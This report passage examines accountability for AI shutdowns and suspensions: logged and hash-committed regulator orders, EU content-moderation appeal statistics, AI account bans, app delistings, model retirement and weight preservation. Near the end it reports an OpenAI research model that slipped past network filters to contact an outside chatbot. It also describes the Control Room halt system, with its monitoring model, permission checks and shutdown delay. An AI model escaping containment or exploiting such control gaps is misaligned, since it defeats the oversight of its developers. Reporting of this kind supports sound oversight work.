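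| System and version | Courier 3.1, with the host's identifier for that version |
| Scope | All customers of the named host; all functions |
| Time of effect | March 3, 14:01 UTC |
| Expiry | March 17, 14:01 UTC, unless the regulator renews the order |
| Hash of the reasons | A 32-byte value |
| Reviewer | The tribunal that will hear objections |
| Later outcome | Empty at first |

The outcome of an appeal has to go into a new entry that refers to the original one, because a log does not allow changes to old entries. Under SCITT, several issuers can make statements about the same subject, so the tribunal could register its own decision and the regulator could not hide a defeat. AGTP-LOG would not let the tribunal do this, because only the platform can write to its log.

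### Keeping the reasons secret

The statement of reasons explains how the trick works, so the regulator cannot safely publish it yet. Birkholz and colleagues allow an issuer to register the hash of a sensitive document instead of the document itself. Adding a random value turns this into a secure hash commitment:

1. The regulator finishes the statement of reasons, m, and generates a random value, r, of 32 bytes.
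2. It computes c = SHA-256(r || m), where || again means "followed by", and puts c in the log entry.
3. It sends r and m privately to the tribunal on the same day.
4. The tribunal computes the hash itself and checks that the result equals c.

Without the random value r, an outsider could discover the reasons by hashing each plausible version of the statement and looking for a match with c. Official statements use standard wording, so there may be only a few thousand versions to try. With r included, the outsider would also have to guess r, which has 2^256 possible values, far too many for any computer to try.

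The regulator cannot rewrite its reasons, because it has no practical way to find a second pair of r and m with the same hash. The log shows that c existed when the operator signed the receipt, so the regulator cannot invent its reasons after the developer objects.

All this depends on the third step, because a regulator that kept r to itself could later say it had lost the value, and then nobody could check anything. The tribunal should therefore test the commitment on the first day, even if it hears the case later.

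The regulator could also divide the document into parts and commit to each with a different random value. It could publish its legal argument immediately, show the developer the technical evidence and reveal an informant's name only to the tribunal. Each reader could check the parts they received without seeing the rest.

### From order to publication

If the regulator wants to keep the entire entry secret until the host has acted, it can first register only a hash commitment to the entry and publish the text later.

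| Time (UTC) | Step |
|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | An official signs the order; the regulator has already finished the statement of reasons |
| 14:00:05 | The regulator sends a commitment to the entry to two logs with different operators |
| 14:00:07 | Both logs return signed receipts |
| 14:00:15 | The regulator sends the order, the entry, its random value and the receipts to the host, and the reasons to the tribunal |
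| 14:01 | The host checks the signature and receipts, stops the agent's program and starts revoking its credentials |
| 14:06 | Seven of eight gateways have confirmed; the host registers a report that names the eighth |
| 14:20 | Engineers disconnect the eighth gateway; the host registers a second report |
| 16:00 | The regulator publishes the entry and its random value, and anyone can check them against the logs |

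These times are illustrative, but existing targets suggest they are realistic. Courtney and colleagues want an ANS log to add a typical entry in under half a second and a revoked identity certificate to appear as revoked within five minutes. Logging delays the order in this example by only a few seconds.

The host's reports are needed because of the failures that Liu and colleagues, and Zhu and Wang, describe. The reports should also list any payments Courier had already sent to a bank's queue, since stopping the program would not cancel them. Monitors can see from 14:00 that the regulator has registered something, and they can ask why if no text appears that afternoon. The regulator can delay publication, but if it drops an embarrassing order, the registration will still be visible.

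### False reasons and unlogged orders

Birkholz and colleagues point out that registering a statement proves only that the issuer made it. The regulator could commit to a false account of Courier's faults, and every hash would still match. The log would only stop the regulator from switching to a better account later, but this can still be useful. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, officials finished the memorandum with their reasons three days after Hegseth announced the decision. If he had needed a log entry before the announcement, officials would have had no finished memorandum to hash.

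A log also cannot reveal an order that was never entered in it, such as one an official could give the host by telephone. Certificate Transparency deals with the equivalent problem by having browsers reject unlogged certificates, and the SCITT standard similarly advises against accepting statements that have no receipt. The hosts, stores and credential issuers that carry out shutdown orders would likewise have to refuse any order without a receipt.

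Under present law, a host that refused a government order because it was not logged would probably be taking a serious risk. An otherwise valid order does not normally lose its force because it is missing from a log that no statute mentions. If Anthropic had ignored the June export-control order on those grounds, it could have faced penalties. A contract between the host and its customers would not help much, since private parties generally cannot agree to disregard a lawful order.

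A legislature could change this by giving shutdown orders no legal force until the recipient has a receipt. This simple rule could delay an urgent order if the logs were offline. A less strict version would let the host obey at once but require it to register the order within an hour if the regulator had not. The order would lapse if neither registered it. The law would also have to override any secrecy clause that barred the host from registering the order, though registering only a commitment would disclose very little.

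When a company makes a decision about its own service, such as a host cutting off a customer, it also carries out that decision, so nobody else can refuse to act without a receipt. Companies' own decisions were the largest group in Perez's count. But a shutdown is easier to notice than a rogue certificate, because customers lose access. If the law required companies to log such decisions, a customer could look for the entry and complain if there was none. Quiet restrictions, such as a lower usage limit, would be harder to catch this way.

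### What public entries could tell an attacker

Attackers can learn from the published entry for Courier 3.1 that this version has a serious fault, then look for the fault in copies that other hosts run or people have downloaded. But the entry also lets honest operators know about the fault when they might otherwise keep running the version. The regulator should therefore contact every host it knows of before publishing. For an open-weight model it cannot reach everyone, so it has to weigh the benefit of warning users against the risk of helping attackers.

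A malicious operator could also watch the log and move its agent elsewhere before the host acts. The two-hour delay in the example reduces this risk, but a commitment still reveals that something has happened. Birkholz and colleagues warn that people can learn about the order of events by comparing a log with other records. A thief who had just robbed a Courier customer might see a new commitment a few minutes later and guess that the regulator had noticed. To hide the timing of its orders, the regulator could register blank entries at random moments. It would have to open the blanks later too, because otherwise it could pass off a real order as a blank.

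Vague entries would give attackers less information but make the log less useful. If an entry said only that the regulator had stopped "an AI system", nobody could tell whether the regulator had spared a rival system with the same fault. The regulator could reasonably keep the technical details secret until the developer has fixed the fault, which may take weeks. The name of the system, the legal basis and the expiry date rarely need to stay secret for more than a few hours after the host has acted.

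## What happens when platforms' moderation decisions are appealed

The designers of AI agent logs have mostly left appeals for later. Social media platforms already handle millions of appeals, because they restrict posts and accounts first and hear objections afterwards. The European Union requires them to publish the outcomes. No other field has as much data on decisions that take effect immediately and are reviewed later, but the data are less informative than they appear about how often the original decisions were wrong.

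### How an appeal works in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act has applied in full since February 2024. When a platform removes a post, makes it harder to find or suspends an account, the Act sets out what happens next:

1. Under Article 17, the platform sends the user a statement of reasons. It must describe the restriction, the facts behind it, any use of automation, the rule that applies and why the content falls under it, and how to challenge the decision.
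2. Under Article 24(5), the platform sends a copy without personal data to the European Commission's public database "without undue delay".
3. Under Article 20, the user can complain to the platform for free, and the platform must reconsider. It may not leave the answer to software alone.
4. Under Article 21, the user can take the dispute to an out-of-court settlement body, an organisation that a national regulator has certified as independent. The body has up to 90 days to decide. The platform must cooperate in good faith but need not obey the result.

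Users can also go to court. People who reported a post can use the same appeals if the platform leaves it up.

The post normally stays down during the dispute, so each removal works like a small emergency order. In December 2025, for example, a Czech photographer disputed Facebook's removal of an artistic nude that he or she had blurred to comply with the rules. The dispute body agreed, and Facebook restored the picture in March. The Act gives dispute bodies more protection, since a regulator must hear a body's side before revoking its certification, under a clause reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*.

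*The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) counts eleven certified out-of-court dispute bodies. All are currently free to users, and the platform pays the fees whether it wins or loses. The paper argues that these fees now reward bodies for the number of disputes they handle, not the quality of their work.

### How often platforms reverse themselves

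By February 2026, users had appealed 165 million moderation decisions to the platforms that made them, and the platforms had reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In the first half of 2025, 99% of all moderation decisions enforced the platforms' own terms, not the law.

*DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* gives more detail about appeals, based on an analysis of the reports that large platforms filed for the second half of 2025.

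| Platform | Complaints | Reversed in full or in part |
|---|---|---|
| All that disclosed outcomes | 45.3 million | 39.1% |
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Search | 17.8 million | Not disclosed |

YouTube's low rate could mean that it makes fewer mistakes than TikTok, that it receives more complaints without merit, or that it is more reluctant to admit errors. In those six months it suspended about 1.5 million users for repeatedly filing baseless complaints. That fits the second explanation, but the suspensions could also discourage people with valid complaints.

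An appeal is also less useful if the user cannot explain what went wrong. In October 2025 the Commission provisionally found that Meta's appeals process for Facebook and Instagram did not let users add explanations or evidence (the law firm Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*). Meta said it was complying with the Act. On November 30, 2026, the Commission made a set of Meta's promises legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out (European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Users will get a text box and be able to attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). Ströbele Romero (2026) objects in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* that these changes do not solve the problem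 of unjustified account suspensions.

### Wins on the merits and wins by default

Very few users take their appeals to an outside body. Large platforms reported 14,989 out-of-court disputes for the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 complaints they decided themselves. The outside bodies ruled on 7,770 disputes, 85.5% of them against the platform. That percentage is misleading because it includes cases in which nobody examined the content.

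Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) shows how large the difference can be. The centre, based in Ireland, asks the platform for the disputed post and checks whether the decision followed the platform's own rules. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the centre may rule for the user by default. These are its results from April 2025 to March 2026:

| Dispute | Decided after reviewing the content | Overturned on review | Decided by default |
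|---|---|---|---|
| Removed posts | Almost 600 | 52% | About 1,200 |
| Posts left up | Over 2,100 | 63% | About 1,100 |
| Suspended accounts | Fewer than 150 | 35% | Roughly 5,000 |
| All disputes | 2,907 | 59% | 7,378 |

Users won 88% of cases if defaults count as wins. They won 59% of the cases decided on the merits, but only about a third of those involving suspensions. A default ruling means that the platform didn't supply the evidence, not that its decision was wrong.

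When platforms send the centre nothing, some say they cannot find the post that triggered a suspension, or that suspensions for repeated violations fall outside Article 21. YouTube's reason in 2025 was that the centre lacked adequate privacy safeguards, according to The Sun Malaysia's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*. YouTube has since agreed with the centre on how to share data and has begun sending material.

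User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, reports a similar gap. It rejected the platform's decision in 84.4% of all concluded cases but in 72.1% of those it examined on the merits, according to *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* by Eder, Russo and colleagues, some of whom work for User Rights. Its rate on the merits is higher than that of Appeals Centre Europe, but it is not necessarily more generous, since the two bodies receive different disputes.

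Platforms often don't change their decisions after a user wins an appeal. User Rights calculates that TikTok ended up handling content as it had recommended in nearly 90% of cases, and Meta in about 13%. These figures include cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform. Appeals Centre Europe, whose decisions took 65 days on average, often cannot find out whether platforms carried them out. An outside study that the Commission published in November 2026 (European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*) concluded that the system works but depends on better cooperation. Two of the five problem areas it identified were the exchange of case information and the implementation of decisions.

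### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta also created its own review body, the Oversight Board, which it funds through a separate trust. The board began taking cases in 2020. Each year it chooses a few dozen cases from hundreds of thousands of appeals, usually because they raise a wider question. Meta has promised to follow the board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law, but it can reject the board's policy recommendations.

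In 2023 the Oversight Board decided about 50 cases and overturned Meta's original decision in roughly nine out of ten. The board looks for hard or troubling cases, so we can infer almost nothing about ordinary removals from this rate. Meta also often admits its mistake as soon as the board selects a post.

Meta's Oversight Board can take up to 90 days to decide a standard case. It also has an expedited procedure for urgent cases, which has a limit of 30 days and can produce a ruling in as little as 48 hours. The board first used this procedure in December 2023, to review Meta's removal of two videos from the war between Israel and Hamas. It ruled on both 12 days after announcing the cases. It can move this quickly partly because it takes few urgent cases.

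The board's best-known ruling concerned Facebook's emergency suspension of Donald Trump's account in January 2021, after his supporters attacked the US Capitol. In May the board upheld the suspension but said Facebook should not have made it indefinite without any standard for lifting it. It gave the company six months to choose a proportionate penalty, and Facebook settled on two years. The June export controls on Anthropic's models raised the same question of how long an emergency measure should last.

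### What the public database leaves out

Before the database existed, researchers mostly had totals covering six months or more. *Automated Transparency* (2024) called the database revolutionary because it contains an entry for each moderation decision. But platforms write the entries themselves, and the public version does not include the moderated posts.

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, tested the entries against a second source. They collected all 630 million statements that eight large platforms submitted for the second half of 2025 and compared them with the totals in the same platforms' half-yearly reports. For actions that a platform took on its own initiative under its own terms, the two counts should match. Some were close, but others were far apart:

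| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

Many entries were also late. Half of X's entries arrived more than a month after the decision, and TikTok submitted nothing on 36 days. X reported making nearly all its decisions without automation and on the day the content appeared, a combination Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked no database entries as fully automated.

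These problems date back to the database's first 100 days. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) examined 353 million statements from that period and found widespread inconsistencies, with X the worst. It also noted that the form had no explicit way to record action against an account. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) attributed the problems to self-reporting, which lets platforms choose what to disclose, and to a form that accepts vague answers.

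*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) examines whether a reader could understand and challenge a decision from its database entry alone. It lists ten questions that a good record should answer. The database's format covers four of them in full and two in part, but has no place for the other four, which include how to challenge the decision. Brandes also examined 25 real statements, each from a different platform. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the content fell under the rule. A language model did the coding and Brandes checked it, so the exact count is less certain than the general pattern. Users may receive more detail than the public does.

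Unlike an unlogged certificate, a post's removal takes effect even if the platform never logs it. A regulator that notices the missing entry may later fine the platform.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts. Users appeal 3% of the removals, or 30,000, and the platform reverses 40% of those, or 12,000, so appeals correct 1.2% of all removals. Nobody has reviewed the other 970,000 again, and the 40% reversal rate isn't a reliable estimate of how many of them were mistakes.

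The table shows what different error rates among those 970,000 would mean, assuming that every decision on appeal was right.

| Error rate among removals nobody appealed | Errors left uncorrected | Share of all errors that appeals corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 1% | 9,700 | 55% |
| 5% | 48,500 | 20% |
| 40% | 388,000 | 3% |

All four rows are compatible with the same overturn rate. The true figure could be low, because people who know they broke a rule have little reason to appeal. It could also be high, because many users with a good case never learn that they have a right to appeal, cannot follow a vague explanation, or decide that one post is not worth the trouble.

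The results at Appeals Centre Europe depend heavily on who brings disputes. Three groups that campaign against hate speech brought more than 1,000 of the 2,907 disputes it decided on the merits, and they won 68% of the time. Without them, the overall win rate would have been about 54% instead of 59%, with no change in the platforms' behavior.

Platforms' own accuracy figures also leave it unclear how many moderation decisions are wrong. TikTok reported that 97.6% of the items its automated systems identified as violations in the second half of 2025 were violations. If that rate held for all 258.7 million actions in its report, about 6.2 million were wrong. Yet TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions on appeal in the same period. The two figures may measure different things, since some appeals concern posts that TikTok left up and the accuracy figure covers only automated systems. Still,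 it would be strange for reversals to exceed the total number of errors by about 900,000, since appeals are unlikely to catch every error.

### How a random audit would fill the gap

An auditor could estimate the missing error rate by drawing removals at random, whether or not anyone complained about them. In the example above, the procedure would be:

1. The auditor, not the platform, draws 2,000 of the 970,000 removals that nobody appealed.
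2. The platform supplies each post, its context and the rule in force at the time.
3. Two reviewers judge each removal separately, without knowing the platform's reasoning, and a third settles any disagreement.
4. The auditor publishes the error rate with its margin of uncertainty, and the platform restores the posts it removed by mistake.

Suppose the reviewers find 80 mistakes, or 4%. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96 / 2,000), or about 0.9 percentage points. The true rate is probably between 3.1% and 4.9%, or 30,000 to 47,000 uncorrected errors. The 12,000 successful appeals would then have corrected between a fifth and just over a quarter of all the mistakes. The margin depends almost entirely on the size of the sample, so a platform with a hundred times as many removals would not need a larger sample.

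The auditor needs a complete list of moderation decisions to sample from. The Commission's database was incomplete for several platforms, so a sample from it would miss any decisions they had not reported. The auditor would have to use each platform's internal records and check their total against other evidence.

Missing posts would also be a problem, as they are for the dispute bodies. If the platform failed to supply 200 of the 2,000 posts and the reviewers found 80 mistakes among the rest, the error rate in the sample could be from 4% to 14%. An auditor who ignored the missing posts would reward a platform for losing posts it had moderated wrongly. The auditor should publish the whole range, which gives the platform a reason to find the missing posts.

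An auditor who samples only removed posts can find posts the platform should have left up, but not harmful posts it missed. To find those, the auditor would also need to sample posts still online.

### What carries over to AI shutdowns

The Digital Services Act already applies to AI companies in some ways. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). But the appeal system described here is for users who dispute a company's decision, so it would not help a developer challenge a government's order to switch off its model.

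Government orders against AI systems are also too rare for the kind of statistics used in content moderation. Suppose a regulator issues ten orders in a year and a tribunal overturns six. Even if those ten were typical of the regulator's work, the long-run rate of bad orders could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%. Reading the six rulings would be more informative than calculating a percentage.

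A tribunal, however, can review all ten orders whether or not anyone appeals, so nobody has to guess about the unappealed ones. This also helps when a developer doesn't appeal because it wants to preserve its relationship with the regulator. Random audits make more sense when there are many decisions, as when a registry delists agents in bulk or an AI company suspends customers' accounts.

Most moderation appeals are too slow to serve as a model for appeals against AI shutdowns. Appeals Centre Europe takes 65 days on average. At that pace, a ruling on the June order against Anthropic would have come more than six weeks after Fable 5 was back online. The Oversight Board's 12 days would have been just quick enough. Delay also harms a developer far more than it usually harms the owner of a deleted post.

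Secret evidence makes review harder still. A developer appealing a shutdown may not know what the regulator saw or what test it applied, whereas a user appealing a removed post normally knows what they posted, and the reviewer needs only the post and the published rule. Account suspensions are the closest comparison, because they often rest on a history that only the platform can assemble. Appeals Centre Europe was able to review fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible disputes over suspensions. A tribunal for AI shutdowns would probably fail in the same way if it had to request the evidence after an appeal arrived, so the regulator should have to send the tribunal its evidence when it issues the order.

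Default rulings would work poorly in appeals against AI shutdowns. They have not persuaded platforms to send their material, presumably because a platform can ignore the result. A binding default would put more pressure on a regulator, but it could also put a dangerous model back online because an official missed a deadline. An immediate hearing before a judge would be a safer penalty when the regulator fails to submit its file.

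A second look by the original decision-maker is easier to adopt. User Rights forwards each complaint to the platform before starting its own review, and 35.8% of its completed cases ended at that stage because the platform reversed its decision. A regulator could likewise reconsider a shutdown decision within a day or two. The Pentagon, for instance, dropped its most alarming claim about Claude soon after Anthropic answered it. But a second look depends on the decision-maker's willingness to admit a mistake. It resolved more than half of User Rights' cases at one platform and only about 2% at another.

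## How AI companies and app stores suspend, withdraw and delist

Most people who lose access to an AI system can appeal only to the company that cut them off. AI companies close accounts, app stores remove software and developers retire models under contracts that customers accepted when they signed up. These contracts usually give the company wide discretion, and a lawsuit would often cost the customer more than the lost access was worth.

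### Banned accounts

Anthropic publishes the clearest figures. It releases totals every six months on its web page *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), which began as *Platform Security* (2025).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
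| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

In the first half of 2026, bans rose almost eightfold and the share of successful appeals more than tripled. Anthropic doesn't explain either change. Its detection systems may have started catching more innocent users, its reviewers may have become more lenient, or a single batch of mistaken bans may account for many of the reversals. A broader definition of a ban is a less likely explanation, because Anthropic described its grounds for bans in the same words in January and July.

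The totals also combine very different cases. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated violations of the usage policy, breaches of the terms of service and opening an account from an unsupported location as grounds for a ban. Anthropic does not give a figure for each ground, separate businesses from individuals or report how long appeals take. One person can open thousands of accounts, so 11.4 million bans could involve far fewer people. As with moderation appeals, the overturn rate covers only the bans that were appealed, about 3.5% of the total.

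Banned users can appeal by logging in and filling out a form. People with individual accounts can still export their data after a ban for misuse.

OpenAI publishes less about its bans than Anthropic does. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* covers other figures, such as 620 government requests for non-content user data in the first half of 2026 and 126,597 child-safety reports. No AI Lockout's *Public Data. Public Sources*, a campaign page that collects such figures, found no table from OpenAI comparable to Anthropic's. OpenAI's European reports include accounts closed over content, but not every kind of ban. OpenAI should soon have to report every six months, because ChatGPT now counts as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act.

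Google reports on enforcement at YouTube and several other services, but it doesn't seem to publish a comparable count of bans and appeals for its Gemini chatbot. People use Gemini through a general Google account, so losing the whole account could also cut them off from their email.

Under *Transparency and content moderation*, OpenAI "may notify" users of the reasons for a decision but does not promise to. Users can appeal by email or through customer support. In the forum post *Pro account mistakenly banned on June 25* (2026), a paying customer who described relying on ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex for daily study and programming reported losing both without a clear explanation. Several days later, the customer was still waiting for a reply to an appeal. This is one person's unconfirmed account, and OpenAI publishes no figures on how common such waits are.

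### Apps removed from Apple's store

Apple reports more detail about apps than AI companies do about accounts. It started publishing these reports because it had promised them in a 2021 settlement with developers who had sued it, according to MacRumors' *Apple Shares 2024 App Store Data* (2025). The latest figures are in Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report*.

| | Removed or terminated | Appeals | Restored | Restored, as a share of appeals |
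|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apps | 166,899 | 26,305 | 423 | 1.6% |
| Developer accounts | 193,035 | 10,127 | 499 | 4.9% |

iClarified (2025) reported that in 2024 Apple restored 421 apps after 26,224 appeals (1.6%) and 225 developer accounts after 8,132 appeals (2.8%). Apple attributes the low rates to the kind of developer who appeals, since most of the apps and accounts involved fraud or, in the case of apps, other illegality. That is plausible, because fraud accounted for 90,608 of the app removals and all but 333 of the developer account terminations. But Apple decides both what counts as fraud and whether the appeal succeeds, and outsiders have no sample of cases to check.

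Apple removed another 72,271 apps in a clean-up of outdated ones. Their developers may have stopped maintaining them, which would be another reason not to compare Apple's figures with Anthropic's. Apple also does not count AI apps separately, so readers cannot tell from the report how often it delists them.

Apple reports the apps it removes at governments' request separately from those it removes by its own decision. In 2025 it removed 2,045 apps at governments' request, including 1,213 for Russia, and it removed each app only in the country that requested it. The 39 apps removed for the United States were from ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. Apple took them down to comply with a US law and restored them on February 13, 2025, under an executive order. AI companies could easily publish the same breakdown.

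### What EU law gives business users

A developer that sells apps to European consumers has rights beyond its contract. Regulation 2019/1150 covers online marketplaces, app stores and other services through which businesses reach consumers. It treats a suspension differently from a complete termination:

- To restrict or suspend an individual product, the platform must give the business a statement of reasons before the decision takes effect or at the same moment.
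- To end its whole service to the business, the platform must give the statement at least 30 days ahead.
- The statement must describe the specific facts, including any complaint from a third party, and the contract term that applies.
- The business can use a free internal complaints system to dispute the facts. If it wins, the platform must restore its access and data without undue delay. Small platforms need not run such a system.
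- The platform must also name mediators and pay a reasonable share of their costs.

The 30 days do not apply if the law requires the platform to act sooner, if national law gives it an overriding reason to terminate, or if it can show that the business repeatedly broke the terms. A platform can also withhold its reasons if it can show repeated breaches or if the law forbids it to disclose them. There is no general exception for dangerous apps, but a platform hardly needs one because it can suspend an app immediately, giving its reasons at the same time, and decide later whether to end the whole relationship.

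Few developers use the complaints system. Apple received 48 complaints under it in the year to July 12, 2025, and took an average of 3.96 days to deal with them, according to its *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system*. A large platform can therefore review a delisting within a week, at least when it receives few complaints.

The regulation is still in force, but the European Commission has proposed repealing it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. According to the legislative tracker BILL, the EU's institutions were negotiating the proposal in October 2026, and some provisions would survive the repeal temporarily. The law firm Kennedys, in *Repeals effected by the Digital Omnibus Regulation proposal*, describes the repeals as a consolidation, not a withdrawal of protections. For app developers, that is true only if other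 laws contain the same rights. Göhsl (2026), in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, points out that legislators would first have to amend the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, because it borrows definitions from the regulation.

Even now, the regulation probably does not help a company that buys access to a model and builds its own product on it, because that company is the AI developer's customer and does not reach consumers through the developer's marketplace.

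### Models and agents on public hubs

Hubs for AI models have less formal procedures. In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, uploaded a model called GPT-4chan to Hugging Face. He had trained it on posts from the politics board of 4chan, a forum notorious for hate speech, and had let it post there as if it were human. After researchers objected, Hugging Face disabled downloads but left the model's page up. It added a notice that described how people might misuse the model and directed readers to the page's public discussion for possible next steps.

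Kilcher therefore received a reason, and the public could see the decision and the debate about it. But the debate was not an appeal, because it had no independent reviewer and no deadline.

OpenAI's GPT Store lists customised versions of ChatGPT that users have built. OpenAI can remove one from the store or restrict access to it altogether, but it makes no firmer promise of notice than it does when it bans an account. When a page stays up with an explanation, as on Hugging Face, users can at least see why a tool has disappeared.

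### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

Companies sometimes withdraw models they do not consider faulty. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, an older model, from ChatGPT. Many users had grown attached to GPT-4o's warm and often flattering manner. OpenAI restored it within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, but only for paying subscribers.

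On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, giving users 15 days' notice. OpenAI (2026) said the earlier protest had shown that some people needed more time to move their work, and that the company had since made newer models warmer and easier to customise. It also said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that figure counts everyone on ChatGPT, it understates demand, because most users did not pay and so could not choose the model. The January decision did not change software developers' access to GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface.

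The protest worked faster than any appeal described in the previous section, but it worked because many paying customers complained at once. A single customer with an equally good case would not have had the same influence.

Under its *Model deprecations*, Anthropic announces the retirement of a publicly released model at least 60 days ahead, recommends a replacement and emails customers who are using the old one. It told users of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 30, 2026, and retired the model on November 30. Some cloud firms that resell Claude set their own retirement dates.

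### Why preserved weights make a withdrawal reversible

OpenAI could restore GPT-4o within a day because it still had the model. A developer that keeps a model's weights and the software that runs them can load both onto servers and offer the same model again. If it deletes the weights, it has to repeat the training, which can cost many millions of dollars. The new model would still behave differently because training involves random choices.

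Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of future models it uses heavily in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. It wanted to avoid "irreversibly closing any doors". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies.

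Storing a model's file is cheap, but keeping the model in service is expensive because each model needs its own share of the servers. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but kept it available to paying users of its chatbot and, on request, to programmers. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* does not extend this access to other models. For most retired Claude models, Anthropic has promised only that it could bring them back.

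Preserved weights would also help anyone reviewing a shutdown order. Months later, a tribunal could have experts repeat the test that led to the order on the same model. The developer could publish a hash of the weights when the order takes effect, so that nobody could substitute an improved version unnoticed before the hearing. A regulator could require both steps in every order at little cost. The stored weights would need good security, because a thief who copied a dangerous model could run it anywhere.

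Restoring a model does not bring back customers who have left. Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights would end if the company closed. Creditors could sell a bankrupt developer's weights unless a court or contract prevented the sale.

### OpenAI's training pauses

Companies also stop models that the public has never used. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. The pause covered the company's latest models intended for release, and OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Its reasons were a security incident involving Hugging Face and early evidence that its coming model Astra might be capable enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in OpenAI's safety rules.

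OpenAI also said that its monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams if it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which makes sense for an experiment that no customer depends on.

A month later, on September 20, an internal research model that was supposed to be working without internet access found a gap in the network's filters and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a research question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours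 before someone stopped it by hand.

OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. It said it would resume after validating its fixes and doing more adversarial testing, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards. It decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a new run instead. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that on September 28 the company also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar".

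In November OpenAI described a central halt system for its research computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives a maximum of 35 seconds between a decision to stop a job and the end of the model's output. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains the steps:

1. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model in training.
2. If it finds a serious problem, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped.
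3. The next time the job asks for more output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. It finds that the job does not, and refuses the request.

The delay of up to 35 seconds happens because the software stores a temporary copy of each job's permission, much like the gateways that kept carrying out agents' commands after a revocation. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay.

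If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again. Browsers instead allowed the connection when a certificate check got no answer, and attackers took advantage of that. OpenAI can use the stricter rule because a false alarm would only delay some research. On a public service, the same rule would cause an outage for every customer whenever the halt system had a fault. Control Room covers OpenAI's frontier research, and the company has separate ways to take down its public models.

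When a research job is halted, no customer needs an appeal. Outsiders still have an interest in the record, because only OpenAI knows how many alarms its staff dismissed within the 30 minutes. OpenAI published its report on the September failure voluntarily.

### Discretion and dependence

Companies have good reasons to want discretion over suspensions. Someone using an account to send malware or steal from app buyers can do more harm during a hearing, so the company has to suspend the account first. Many offenders also return under new names. If Anthropic had to explain each of 11.4 million bans individually, much of the effort would go to people who opened accounts in bulk and expected to lose them. And offenders can learn from a detailed explanation which signal exposed them.

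A company can still give a short statement of reasons that names the rule, the date and the general kind of conduct without revealing how it detected the violation. Telling users they were banned for using Claude from an unsupported country gives actual violators almost no useful information, but it shows an innocent traveller what to prove. The number of appeals also looks manageable. Anthropic's 398,000 in six months come to about 2,200 a day, which is a lot of work but far less than reviewing every ban.

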